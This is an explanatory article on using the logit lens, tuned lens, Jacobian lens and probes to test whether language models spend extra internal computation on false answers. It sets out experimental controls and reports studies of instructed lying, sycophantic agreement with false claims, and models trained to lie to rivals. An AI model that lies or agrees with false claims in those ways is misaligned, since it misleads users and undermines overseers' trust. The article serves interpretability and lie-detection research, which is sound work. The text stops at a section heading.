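# Using the Logit Lens and Linear Probes to Test Whether False Statements Take a Language Model Extra Computation

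## What extra computation could mean when a model says something false

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and many psychologists read the delay as a sign of extra mental work. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have asked whether false answers also take a model extra computation. They look for signs of it in the model's internal states, mostly with two tools. The logit lens turns the state of an intermediate layer into a provisional prediction, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as true or false, from the same states. Researchers using either tool still have to decide what to compare, which depends on which false answers count as lies and on what "extra" can mean when a model does the same amount of arithmetic whatever it answers.

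In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to lie about the capital of Australia, and it answered "Melbourne" instead of "Canberra". A model that knew less geography might answer "Sydney" to someone who sincerely wants to know. Both answers are false, but the second is an honest error rather than a lie, because that model did not have the right answer available.

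A model can say something false without lying, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as inaccurate if its belief is false, and as lying if its statement differs from its belief and is meant to be accepted by someone. On this definition, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says "Canberra" to mislead someone has lied, even though its statement is true. As a working test of belief, Ren and colleagues ask the model the question three times without pressure, add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question, and credit the model with a belief only if the answers agree.

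Most work on internal states uses a simpler case, the instructed lie, in which the model is told to give a false answer to a question that it answers correctly when told to be truthful. This leaves out the intent to deceive, since the false answer does not fool a user who has just typed "tell a lie". Ren and colleagues exclude such prompts from their benchmark because they may not produce genuine deceit. But researchers gain control, because they can run the same question through the model twice, once with a truthful answer and once with a lie.

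The requirement that the model can answer correctly is important. Huan and colleagues define the probability of lying as one minus the probability of a correct answer under an instruction to lie, so it is high for any question the model cannot answer, whether or not the model is lying. In one experiment, they used only questions where the probability of a wrong answer was below 0.1 without the instruction and above 0.9 with it. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead sample ten answers to each question and treat the question as known if at least eight are right, and as unknown if at least eight are wrong.

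*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that training objectives lead to honest errors even when the training text contains no errors. In one of its examples, three popular models all gave wrong answers to a question about the title of a researcher's dissertation. Such errors tend to sound confident and plausible, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is a lie.

### What lying costs people

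The usual account is that a liar retrieves the truth, holds it back and picks something else to say, while a truthful speaker only has to retrieve it. *Lying Takes Time*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants. The studies all timed answers by computer and compared lies and truths from the same person. Lies were slower by 1.26 standard deviations. Correcting for small studies with weak results, which seemed to be missing from the literature, reduced the difference to 1.05, still a large effect. The average gap was 115 milliseconds. It was 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield Lie Test, where people answer the same questions both truthfully and falsely, and a cue such as the color of the text signals when to lie. That design is the closest human counterpart to comparing a model's truthful run with its lying run.

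The effect may not hold outside the laboratory. Two earlier meta-analyses of interviews, in which researchers often used stopwatches and asked only a few questions, found gaps close to zero. The explanation is also incomplete. There is decent evidence that the truth comes to mind first. In one experiment, people who pointed at a false answer swerved toward the true one on the way. Suchotzki and colleagues leave open whether people then have to actively suppress the truth.

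Choosing which lie to tell can take extra time. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) showed students a colored square and told them to name either its color or a false one. With two colors, there was only one possible lie, and lying took 53 ms longer than telling the truth. With three colors, and so two possible lies, the gap was 129 ms, although truthful answers took no longer than before. More than half of that gap therefore came with the second option. A fourth color did not reliably increase the gap, which suggests that the added time comes from having to choose at all, not from considering each option. The capital of Australia has one right answer and many wrong ones, so if a model uses more computation for "Melbourne" than for "Canberra", the difference could likewise come from choosing among wrong answers.

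The gap between how long people take to lie and how long they take to answer truthfully can also change when either time changes. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), a later meta-analysis, found that additional mental load narrowed the gap slightly by slowing people's truthful answers.

### Why a forward pass has a fixed cost

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. It then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each layer adds two things to it:

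h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. In this model it has 32 heads per layer, which work in parallel and weight positions differently. At the end of the question about Australia, one head might draw mainly on "Australia" and another on "lie". The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms the information already at each position, one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The whole process from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position before it, so researchers often choose that position as the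 read position, where they examine the internal state.

The amount of computation in a forward pass does not depend on whether the answer is true. Every layer runs, the matrices have the same size each time, and an easy question does not end the pass early. A model with eight billion parameters performs very roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations on each token, about two per parameter, whether the answer is "Canberra" or "Melbourne". Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only some of their MLP blocks, but normally to the same number of them, so they are not much of an exception. A longer prompt requires more operations, but these come from its wording and would be there even if the model ignored an instruction to answer falsely and told the truth.

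So a model cannot take longer over the first token of a lie the way a person can. Any extra computation must be either a difference in how the model uses the fixed amount of computation in each forward pass or the result of additional passes.

### Three meanings of extra computation

Extra computation could mean that the answer settles in a later layer, that the model uses additional components or token positions that a truthful answer does not require, or that the model writes more reasoning before it answers. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a lie might settle later than the truth without using additional components, or the reverse might happen.

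Researchers can find when an answer settles by applying the unembedding to each layer and noting which token ranks first. The settling layer is the first from which the top token stays the same as the final output. Suppose "Canberra" ranks first from layer 20 onward in the truthful run, and "Melbourne" only from layer 26 in the lying run. Both runs use all 32 layers, but the answer settles six layers later in the lying run. To count as evidence that lying takes extra computation, such a delay should hold across many questions, with only one wrong answer to choose from and instructions of similar length and wording. It would count against the idea if the delay vanished once each question had a single wrong answer, or if true answers settled just as late when the model was unsure of them.

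Yang and colleagues give some reason to expect a delay, but also a reason not to attribute it to lying itself. Working mainly with the same Llama model, they looked at the direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. In the early layers, this direction is about the same in honest and lying runs. From around layer 9, the directions for the two kinds of run begin to rotate away from each other, and by the late layers they are nearly opposite. This resembles the order in human lying, where the truth comes first and is then changed. But a similar rotation appeared when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or the right from another person's viewpoint, a task that involves no falsehood. The extra step may occur in any task where a model works out one answer and has to give another.

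All heads and MLP blocks run in every pass, so a test for additional components has to find which ones the output depends on. Researchers do this by ablation, removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. If removing a few heads turned "Melbourne" back into "Canberra" in the lying run and left the truthful run unchanged, the false answer would depend on those heads and the true answer would not. If it disrupted both runs, the heads would be part of ordinary answering. Huan and colleagues report the selective pattern for the MLP blocks at a handful of formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. They also reduced the rate of false answers under a lying instruction to about its ordinary level by removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads.

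*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) suggests instead that lying may mostly reuse parts a model already needs for judging facts. In seven models, it ranks attention heads by how much they write into the residual stream, once during instructed lying and once during sycophancy, where a model goes along with a user's false claim. Of the top 34 heads in Qwen3-8B, 25 were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The paper also finds that the same head positions drive the evaluation of plain factual statements. But in Phi-4 only 10 of the top 40 heads were on both lists, so some heads may serve lying in particular. Ranking heads by output size also shows only which ones are active, and finding which ones the lie depends on requires ablation.

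A lie literally takes more computation only when the model writes more reasoning before it answers, because each token of that reasoning requires another forward pass. If a model reasons longer when it lies than when it answers the same questions truthfully, that would be evidence that lying takes extra computation. Equal lengths would be evidence against this, as would finding that a merely unusual instruction produces reasoning as long as lying does. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) found longer reasoning for lies, but also for answers under an instruction to disregard the truth.

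### Entropy, KL divergence and AUROC

Three quantities come up again and again in these comparisons. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over all tokens t, and the result is in bits. The entropy is 0 if "Canberra" has all the probability, and 2 bits if four cities have a quarter each. A model told to lie could well be near 2 bits just because Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane are equally good false answers. High entropy in a lying run is therefore weak evidence of extra computation when many lies are available.

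KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. With p as the final prediction and q as the prediction at some earlier layer, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t)]

Say the final layer gives "Melbourne" 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.1. A layer that gives them 0.5 each is 0.53 bits away, and a layer that has them the other way round is 2.54 bits away. The order of p and q matters, since swapping them changes the 0.53 to 0.74. In a plot over the layers, a curve that stays high for longer means the prediction reaches its final form later. However, each run is measured against its own final prediction, so a lying run and a truthful run have different targets.

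AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates two groups. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose the detector's score is the settling layer, two lying runs settle at layers 24 and 27, and two truthful runs settle at layers 20 and 25. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and a truth, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the detector separates the cases well but with its scores reversed. The lying runs settle three layers later on average, yet the detector still gets one pair in four wrong, so a real difference between groups can be a poor basis for judging a single answer.

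## Reading a prediction at each layer

Researchers need a prediction from every layer to find a settling layer or to plot entropy or KL divergence over the layers, but a model normally produces one only after the last layer. They get the earlier predictions with a lens, a calculation that turns an intermediate state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The three main lenses can disagree about the same layer, so whether the prediction for a lie settles late can depend on the lens.

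### The logit lens

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the simplest one, the logit lens, after noticing that the last step of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, also gives sensible predictions for the states of earlier layers. The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream h(l) after each layer l at the read position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to h(l). In Llama models, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight.
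3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get the token scores, or logits.
4. Apply softmax.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer.

As a formula:

LogitLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

Each row of W_U belongs to one token, and the token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalized state. "Canberra" therefore scores high when the state points in the direction of the "Canberra" row. The method needs no training, and one run of the model produces the states for all layers.

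At the last layer, the logit lens gives exactly the model's own output. Applying it to earlier layers assumes that they use the same coordinate system as the last layer, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and the last few layers have little left to add. But training doesn't force a middle layer to store "Canberra" in the direction that the unembedding uses for it, as long as later layers can convert it to that direction.

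### A change of mind that never happened

A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream shows the problem. Its vocabulary has two tokens, with unembedding rows Canberra = (1, 0) and Sydney = (0, 1), and we ignore normalization for now. At some middle layer, the state is h = (0, 3). The logit lens gives Canberra a score of 1×0 + 0×3 = 0 and Sydney a score of 0×0 + 1×3 = 3. Softmax gives Sydney a probability of e³/(e⁰ + e³), about 95%.

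Now suppose that the later layers always swap the two coordinates, here by adding (3, −3) to the residual stream. The final state is (3, 0), and the model outputs "Canberra" with a probability of 95%. (With Llama's normalization and equal weights, both figures would be 80%, and the same city would come first.) A large second coordinate already meant Canberra at the earlier layer, but a logit lens plot makes the model appear to switch its answer from Sydney to Canberra.

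If the same model lies by saying "Sydney", everything is the other way round:

| Run | State at the middle layer | Logit lens reading | Final state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | (0, 3) | Sydney, 95% | (3, 0) | Canberra, 95% |
| Lying | (3, 0) | Canberra, 95% | (0, 3) | Sydney, 95% |

The prediction switches between the true and false answers in both runs, from true to false in the lying run and from false to true in the truthful run. A researcher who plotted only lying runs could easily mistake the switch for evidence that the model fits the usual account of human lying, in which the truth comes first and the lie follows.

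Here, both runs use the same coordinates at each layer, so the error moves both settling layers equally and creates no gap between them. The error could create a gap if the coordinates differed between the runs. The rotation that Yang and colleagues found makes such a difference a real possibility.

In real models, a mismatch usually produces nonsense instead of a plausible wrong city. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) shows this for GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. On a passage from a machine learning paper, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It also failed on BLOOM, a multilingual model. Belrose and colleagues attribute these failures to representational drift, where the same feature can have different directions in different layers. They warn that drift makes even sensible-looking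 readings hard to interpret.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found another sign that early readings are unreliable. They sorted the vocabularies of four models by how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia. Under the logit lens, the top token in an early layer was usually outside the thousand most common. Tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top thousand, so a token chosen at random would usually be one of them too.

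### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed to deal with drift, applies a correction before the unembedding. Each layer has its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l):

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only A(l) and b(l), to bring the lens prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction over a large amount of text:

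minimize the average of D(p_final ‖ p_lens(l))

Here D is the KL divergence. In the two-number model, training would find the matrix that swaps the coordinates. The lens would then give Canberra 95% at the middle layer, and the prediction would no longer appear to change. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more reliable and less biased than the logit lens. Their causal experiments also suggest that it relies on features similar to those the model uses.

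The main objection to the tuned lens is that its training rewards only agreement with the final answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that it therefore tends to skip ahead to that answer. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In one prompt, the model had to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". In the upper layers, the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

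The reading at layer 38 means that the state already contains enough information to predict "red", but the model may not have computed "red" by then. Similarly, when the model is told to lie, an early state might contain that instruction and the fact that the question is about Australia, and a tuned lens might predict "Melbourne" from those alone. The lens would then place the settling layer too early and hide any trace of "Canberra" in between.

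In the earliest layers, the tuned lens may hardly use the state. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the matrix A(l) changed almost nothing. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of b(l), which is the same for every prompt.

A lens that ignored the model's hidden state would do best by predicting every token at its average rate, so its top token would always be a common one. This complicates one of the main findings of Gupta and colleagues, who conclude that models first guess common words and then refine the guess. Under the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens in the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Roughly 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer.

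They first compared the average probability the lens gave each token with the average in the final layer, and the two matched. A lens that ignored the state would also pass this check, so it doesn't settle whether the early guess comes from the model or the lens. They then trained a new lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is better evidence that the guess comes from the model. The source of the guess matters little for comparing lies and truths, because a common word as the top prediction in layer 3 is no evidence about either answer.

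Their results for later layers matter more. On multiple-choice questions, the options A, B, C and D reached the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the model chose among them in the second half, with some bias toward A along the way. On a task with the answers "positive" and "negative", "positive" was ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. If a true-or-false test had a similar default, with "True" leading in the middle layers whatever the question, every lie about a true statement would look like a false answer replacing an honest one.

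Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two stages without relying on a lens. They copied the state from a positive-or-negative question into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the copied state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a late layer. The layer where this changed matched the tuned lens results in three of the four models. The exception was Llama3-8B, partly because the lens ranked "neutral" highly even though it wasn't one of the options.

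The number of tokens in an answer also affects the layer at which it appears. Among correctly recalled facts, one-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. A one-token true answer and a two-token lie could therefore differ by five or ten layers for reasons unrelated to lying. When the models recalled a fact wrongly, longer answers did not take more layers on average, so an adjustment based on correct answers may not work for these errors.

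### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which does not train on the model's output. It relies on how small changes in a state affect what comes later. A Jacobian is a table of such effects: each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the state at layer l. Attention carries information forward, so a change at position t can affect the final state at t and at every later position t′. The J-lens averages over all of these:

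J(l) = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t) ], over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to a model's training data. The result is one matrix per layer, and the reading is

JLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J(l) h(l)))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the two-number model, raising the first number at the middle layer by 1 raises the second number at the end by 1, and raising the second raises the first by the same amount. So J(l) also swaps the two numbers, and the reading is Canberra at 95%. The tuned lens and the J-lens agree there because the later layers only swap the numbers. They differ when the later layers still have something to compute, as with Mars and red.

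Because the average includes later positions, a high-ranking token is one that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts, rather than a prediction of the next token. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. The top token changed to "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few layers.

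Telling the model to ignore a concept also made the concept appear in the reading in some trials, though it almost never appeared without any instruction. Mentioning the concept in the prompt could have nearly as much effect as asking the model to think about it. So if "Canberra" appears in a lying run, the model may not have been about to say it, because naming the city in the prompt could be enough to make it appear.

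The J-lens works well only in part of the model, from about layer 38 to layer 92 of 100 in Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers its readings are mostly noise, and in later ones they turn into the next token. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens just can't read it. Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. If the states at a layer followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the average final state from that position on. Real states are not normally distributed, and the later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the errors from both sources grew with a layer's distance from the output.

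Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbor, and others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or depend on many earlier ones. The reading therefore mostly reflects the next few tokens and a handful of important positions. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made it better at finding intermediate concepts.

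The J-lens is also limited because each of its directions belongs to a single token. "Prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words, and a city whose name takes several tokens may appear only as a fragment. Even within the good range, some readings make no sense to a human.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens was best at finding the concept on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two and substantial on the other four, and the tuned lens came last overall. The tuned lens was, however, best at predicting the model's next token at every layer, while the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on this test through most of the model.

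Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, among them a cynic, a demon and a poet, and read the J-lens at the token that marks the start of the model's turn. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked near the top. This did not happen when the prompt identified the model as Claude, or in the base model, the version before chat training. "Disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the conversations, so the lens was not simply repeating a word from the text. The researchers interpret the words as the model marking its coming answer as fiction.

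The mark appears before the first word of the answer, so it seems to belong to the role and not to any particular false statement. A character who correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia would presumably get it too. A model instructed to lie is also playing a role, so some of the difference between its lying and truthful runs could come from the role-playing rather than the falsehood.

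### Checking the logit lens against Patchscopes

Patchscopes instead uses the model itself to decode a state. A researcher gives the model a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the state at the question mark with the one to be read. The examples set up a pattern of repetition, so the model tends to name whatever the copied state represents. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that inserting the copied state can create conditions unlike those the model was trained in and distort the result.

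Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared Patchscopes with the logit lens on models that write out their reasoning. After each step, they counted a model as committed to the correct answer if the logit lens gave that answer's token a probability above 0.3. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at mid-depth and 74.7% at the final layer. On nearly all the other steps, only Patchscopes found the answer. The logit lens alone found it on 0.0% of steps at mid-depth and 1.5% at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it may miss an answer but rarely reports one that isn't there.

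The conclusion is less secure for the middle layers. In the same experiments, the answer's probability under the logit lens often rose sharply only near the last layers, so the lens had few chances to be wrong in the middle ones. Some of the answers that only Patchscopes found may also not have been in the copied state yet, because that state passes through more layers before the model names the answer. Most importantly, the check covers only the correct answer, so it does not test for the error in the two-number model, where the logit lens shows Sydney while the model is moving toward Canberra.

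In each of four tests, the logit lens and the tuned lens agreed in at least 99.2% of cases on whether a model had committed to an answer. They may not agree as closely on which layer an answer settles in, which is a much finer question.

The logit lens result depends heavily on the position where it is read. In an example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B was solving a math problem and wrote out an inequality that gave the answer, 16. At the end of that step, the logit lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00, even though it was already in the text. One step later, after the model had written that the minimum value is 16, the probability was 1.00. Similarly, if a model starts its reply with "The capital is", it predicts "The" at the position before the reply, and the logit lens may show neither city there.

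### Choosing a lens and testing it first

The tuned lens is the natural choice for finding the layer at which the final answer becomes predictable, with the logit lens as a check. If the prediction settles later for lies than for truths under both lenses, in layers that both can read, drift is a less likely explanation. If only one lens shows a delay, the lens itself may be causing it. The J-lens is a poor choice here because it isn't designed to predict the next token.

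The J-lens is the best of the three lenses for looking for a true answer that the model represents on its way to a false one. The logit lens is a reasonable substitute in the later layers, where its readings largely match those of the J-lens, and the tuned lens is the most likely to miss such an answer. The J-lens also needs little data, since one built from only ten prompts did better than the other two lenses in the tests by Gurnee and colleagues. With any of these lenses, a token in the reading may come from information that later layers never use, as Barez and colleagues point out for the logit lens and the tuned lens. Ablation can test whether later layers use that information.

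The first check is whether the logit lens reproduces the model's own probabilities at the last layer. If it does not, the code has a mistake, often in the normalization. Some libraries return the last state already normalized, and normalizing it again distorts the result.

The next step is to find the layers where the lens gives readable predictions. When the model truthfully answers questions about capitals, for example, the top tokens should be cities, or at least places, from some layer onward. It is best to fix that range before looking at any lying runs and to exclude earlier layers from averages of entropy or KL divergence. Otherwise, noise from those layers could be mistaken for a difference between lies and truths.

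A tuned lens needs two more checks. The first is to give it the state from a different question. If the prediction barely changes, it comes from b(l), not the state. The second is to test whether the lens works equally well on both kinds of run. Its training text probably contains few instructed lies, so it may fit lying runs less well, and a poor fit can look like an answer that settles late.

Before reporting that a model shows no trace of the true answer, researchers should also check that the lens can find a hidden step when there is one. Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6", so the model was using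 that step. If a lens can't find the hidden step in prompts like this, its failure to find "Canberra" when the model lies is very weak evidence that the true answer is absent.

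## Building a fair comparison between truthful and false answers

Any two runs with different prompts differ somehow, so finding a difference between a model's lying and truthful runs with a lens or a probe doesn't by itself show that lying caused it. Researchers have to keep everything else as similar as possible, and they do most of that work before running the model.

### Choosing facts the model knows

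Each question needs exactly one correct answer. If it has two, a model told to lie could give the second one, and the supposed lie would be true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) started from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, and had another model remove questions with incorrect or non-unique answers.

Offering two options, as in "Is the capital of Australia Canberra or Wellington?", helps a lens comparison because it leaves only one false answer. The same two cities can be used in a question about New Zealand, where Wellington is correct. Each city is then the true answer to one question and the false answer to the other, so the truthful and lying runs produce the same words. The order of the options should also vary, in case the model is more likely to choose the first one.

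Next, a knowledge filter removes questions the model can't answer. Cooney and colleagues keep a question only if the model answers it correctly under a neutral prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sample five answers under an ordinary assistant prompt. Repeated sampling guards against lucky guesses, since a model picking at random between two options passes a single check half the time but gets five right in a row only about 3% of the time.

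Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same good guess every time. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found high accuracy on questions about which country something belongs to, even for obscure subjects, and concluded that models often use superficial clues to answer them. For example, a surname can reveal a person's nationality. Asking for the fact in another form, such as "Which country has Canberra as its capital?", catches some of these guesses.

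The filter also selects easy, well-known facts. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.39 for facts about the most popular 5% of subjects and 0.24 for the least popular 62%. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose similarly with popularity, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed below 0.09 at every level. The type of fact also matters. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found that models do well on properties related to countries and poorly on dates. Capitals, the favorite example in this field, are therefore close to the easiest case.

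This filter could exaggerate how much extra computation lying takes. A very familiar answer probably settles early in the truthful run, which leaves more room for the lie to settle later. The gap might be smaller for facts that the model only just knows. Researchers can check this by reporting results separately for questions that passed the filter easily and questions that barely passed. They should also run the filter on separate samples from the ones they compare, because selecting questions for which the truthful run itself went well favors the truthful side.

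### Getting a false answer

Methods milder than an instruction to lie rarely elicit false answers about facts the model knows. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested social pressure on a Qwen chat model, and it led the model to answer falsely on only 1 of 27 facts.

Models also don't always follow an instruction to lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to assess statements incorrectly, answering only "True" or "False". On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly complied, giving the correct answer 10% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version was still correct 60% of the time, and Mistral-7B 92%. If we counted every run under a lying instruction as a lie, most of the answers we labeled as lies in Mistral would be true. We therefore need a second filter that keeps only questions the model answers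 falsely in the lying run. This filter introduces its own bias, since it favors questions on which the instruction works.

A model can also produce false answers by giving the same answer every time. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train models to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Two of the models learned to give rivals the same value every time, so about half of those answers were false only because the bit happened to have the other value. Splitting the false answers by the correct answer exposes this pattern. For example, a model that gives false answers about true statements but never about false ones may be answering "False" every time.

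Using many prompt wordings is also important, because adding more questions to a single lying prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise but provides no information about other prompts. Cooney and colleagues used 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 23 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts aimed at particular behaviors, including seven control pairs for behavior that isn't deceptive, and adds 34 pairs that vary the framing.

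### Fixing the read position and pairing the runs

The read position, usually the last token before the answer, should hold the same token in both runs, and the model should begin its reply with the answer. To ensure this, researchers can ask for only the city's name or start the reply for the model with "The capital is". A position after the answer is less suitable for measuring when the answer settles, because by then the text contains "Canberra" in one run and "Wellington" in the other.

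Researchers then compare the two runs on each question and average the differences. This removes the effects of the question itself, such as its difficulty or length. The two prompts should be as similar as possible, and Jayabahu's differ by only one word. The system prompt gives the secret bit. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the bit and supplies a code, such as K for 1 and L for 0. If the bit is 1, a model that plays correctly answers "K" to the ally and "L" to the rival. Each trial uses newly drawn letters, so neither letter is tied to lying.

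The drawback of this control is that the model only has to copy or reverse a value from its prompt, not recall a fact such as the capital of Australia. When Jayabahu made the models infer the bit instead, none of them lied reliably.

### Rival explanations and their controls

Even with paired runs, a later or less certain prediction in the lying run has at least six explanations other than lying.

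| Rival explanation | How it could produce a difference | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is wrong | Wrong answers may look unusual inside a model even when it has no right answer available | Compare lies with honest errors, ideally with the same wording |
| The model is unsure | Several answers share the probability, and the lead changes between them | Compare lies and truths with equal final probabilities |
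| There are more false answers than true ones | The prediction is spread over many acceptable lies, which raises entropy | Offer two options, one true and one false |
| The lying instruction is longer, rarer or harder to follow | The extra processing comes from the instruction | Use an equally complex instruction that leads to a true answer |
| The model is role-playing | The character affects the internal state, whatever it says | Have the same character give true and false answers |
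| The answer tokens differ in frequency or length | Some answers reach the top rank earlier than others | Use one-token answers, each equally often true and false |

The knowledge filter makes it harder to control for uncertainty because it removes most of the questions that a model answers truthfully but with uncertainty. A strict filter can leave no truthful runs to match with an uncertain lie. A better approach is to set a lower threshold and then match the runs on uncertainty.

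Role-playing is hard to control for at the usual read position, just before the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues gave models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of one lie detector fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the prompt no longer revealed whether the answer was true or false. But the researchers wrote the answers into the conversation, so the model's state at that position is identical in both cases. A lens comparison needs a character who chooses to tell the truth in one run and to lie in the other, as in the game with allies and rivals.

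### An equally complex instruction that yields the truth

An instruction to lie asks the model to work out one answer and give another. A control should require the same steps and still lead to a true statement. With two options, this is easy to arrange:

| Run | Prompt | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | Answer correctly: which city is the capital of Australia, Canberra or Wellington? | Canberra (true) |
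| Lying | Answer incorrectly: which city is the capital of Australia, Canberra or Wellington? | Wellington (false) |
| Control | Answer correctly: which city is not the capital of Australia, Canberra or Wellington? | Wellington (true) |

The lying and control runs end in the same word, and in both the model has to pick the city that isn't the capital. If the model settles on its answer three layers later in both runs than in the truthful run, the delay comes from picking the city that isn't the capital. If it settles later in the lying run than in the control, the cause could be the falsehood or the wording, since "answer incorrectly" is a much rarer request than a question with "not" in it. Testing several versions of each instruction would help separate the two.

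The experiment by Long and colleagues shows why this control is needed. They compared truthful and deceptive prompts with the same number of words, along with a neutral prompt. To measure how much each prompt changed the model's internal state, they used sparse autoencoders, which break that state into many separate features. The truthful and neutral prompts had similar effects, while the deceptive prompt produced a sharp shift, around layers 10 to 15 in the Llama model. But only the deceptive prompt asked for a reversed answer, so the reversal could have caused the shift. It could also have caused the rotation that Yang and colleagues found.

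An instructed lie may be nothing more than a reversed answer, in which case the control removes the effect under study. If a model processes "answer incorrectly" and "name the city that is not the capital" in the same way, its instructed lies take only as much extra computation as any other reversed answer.

### Rift: lying compared with being wrong

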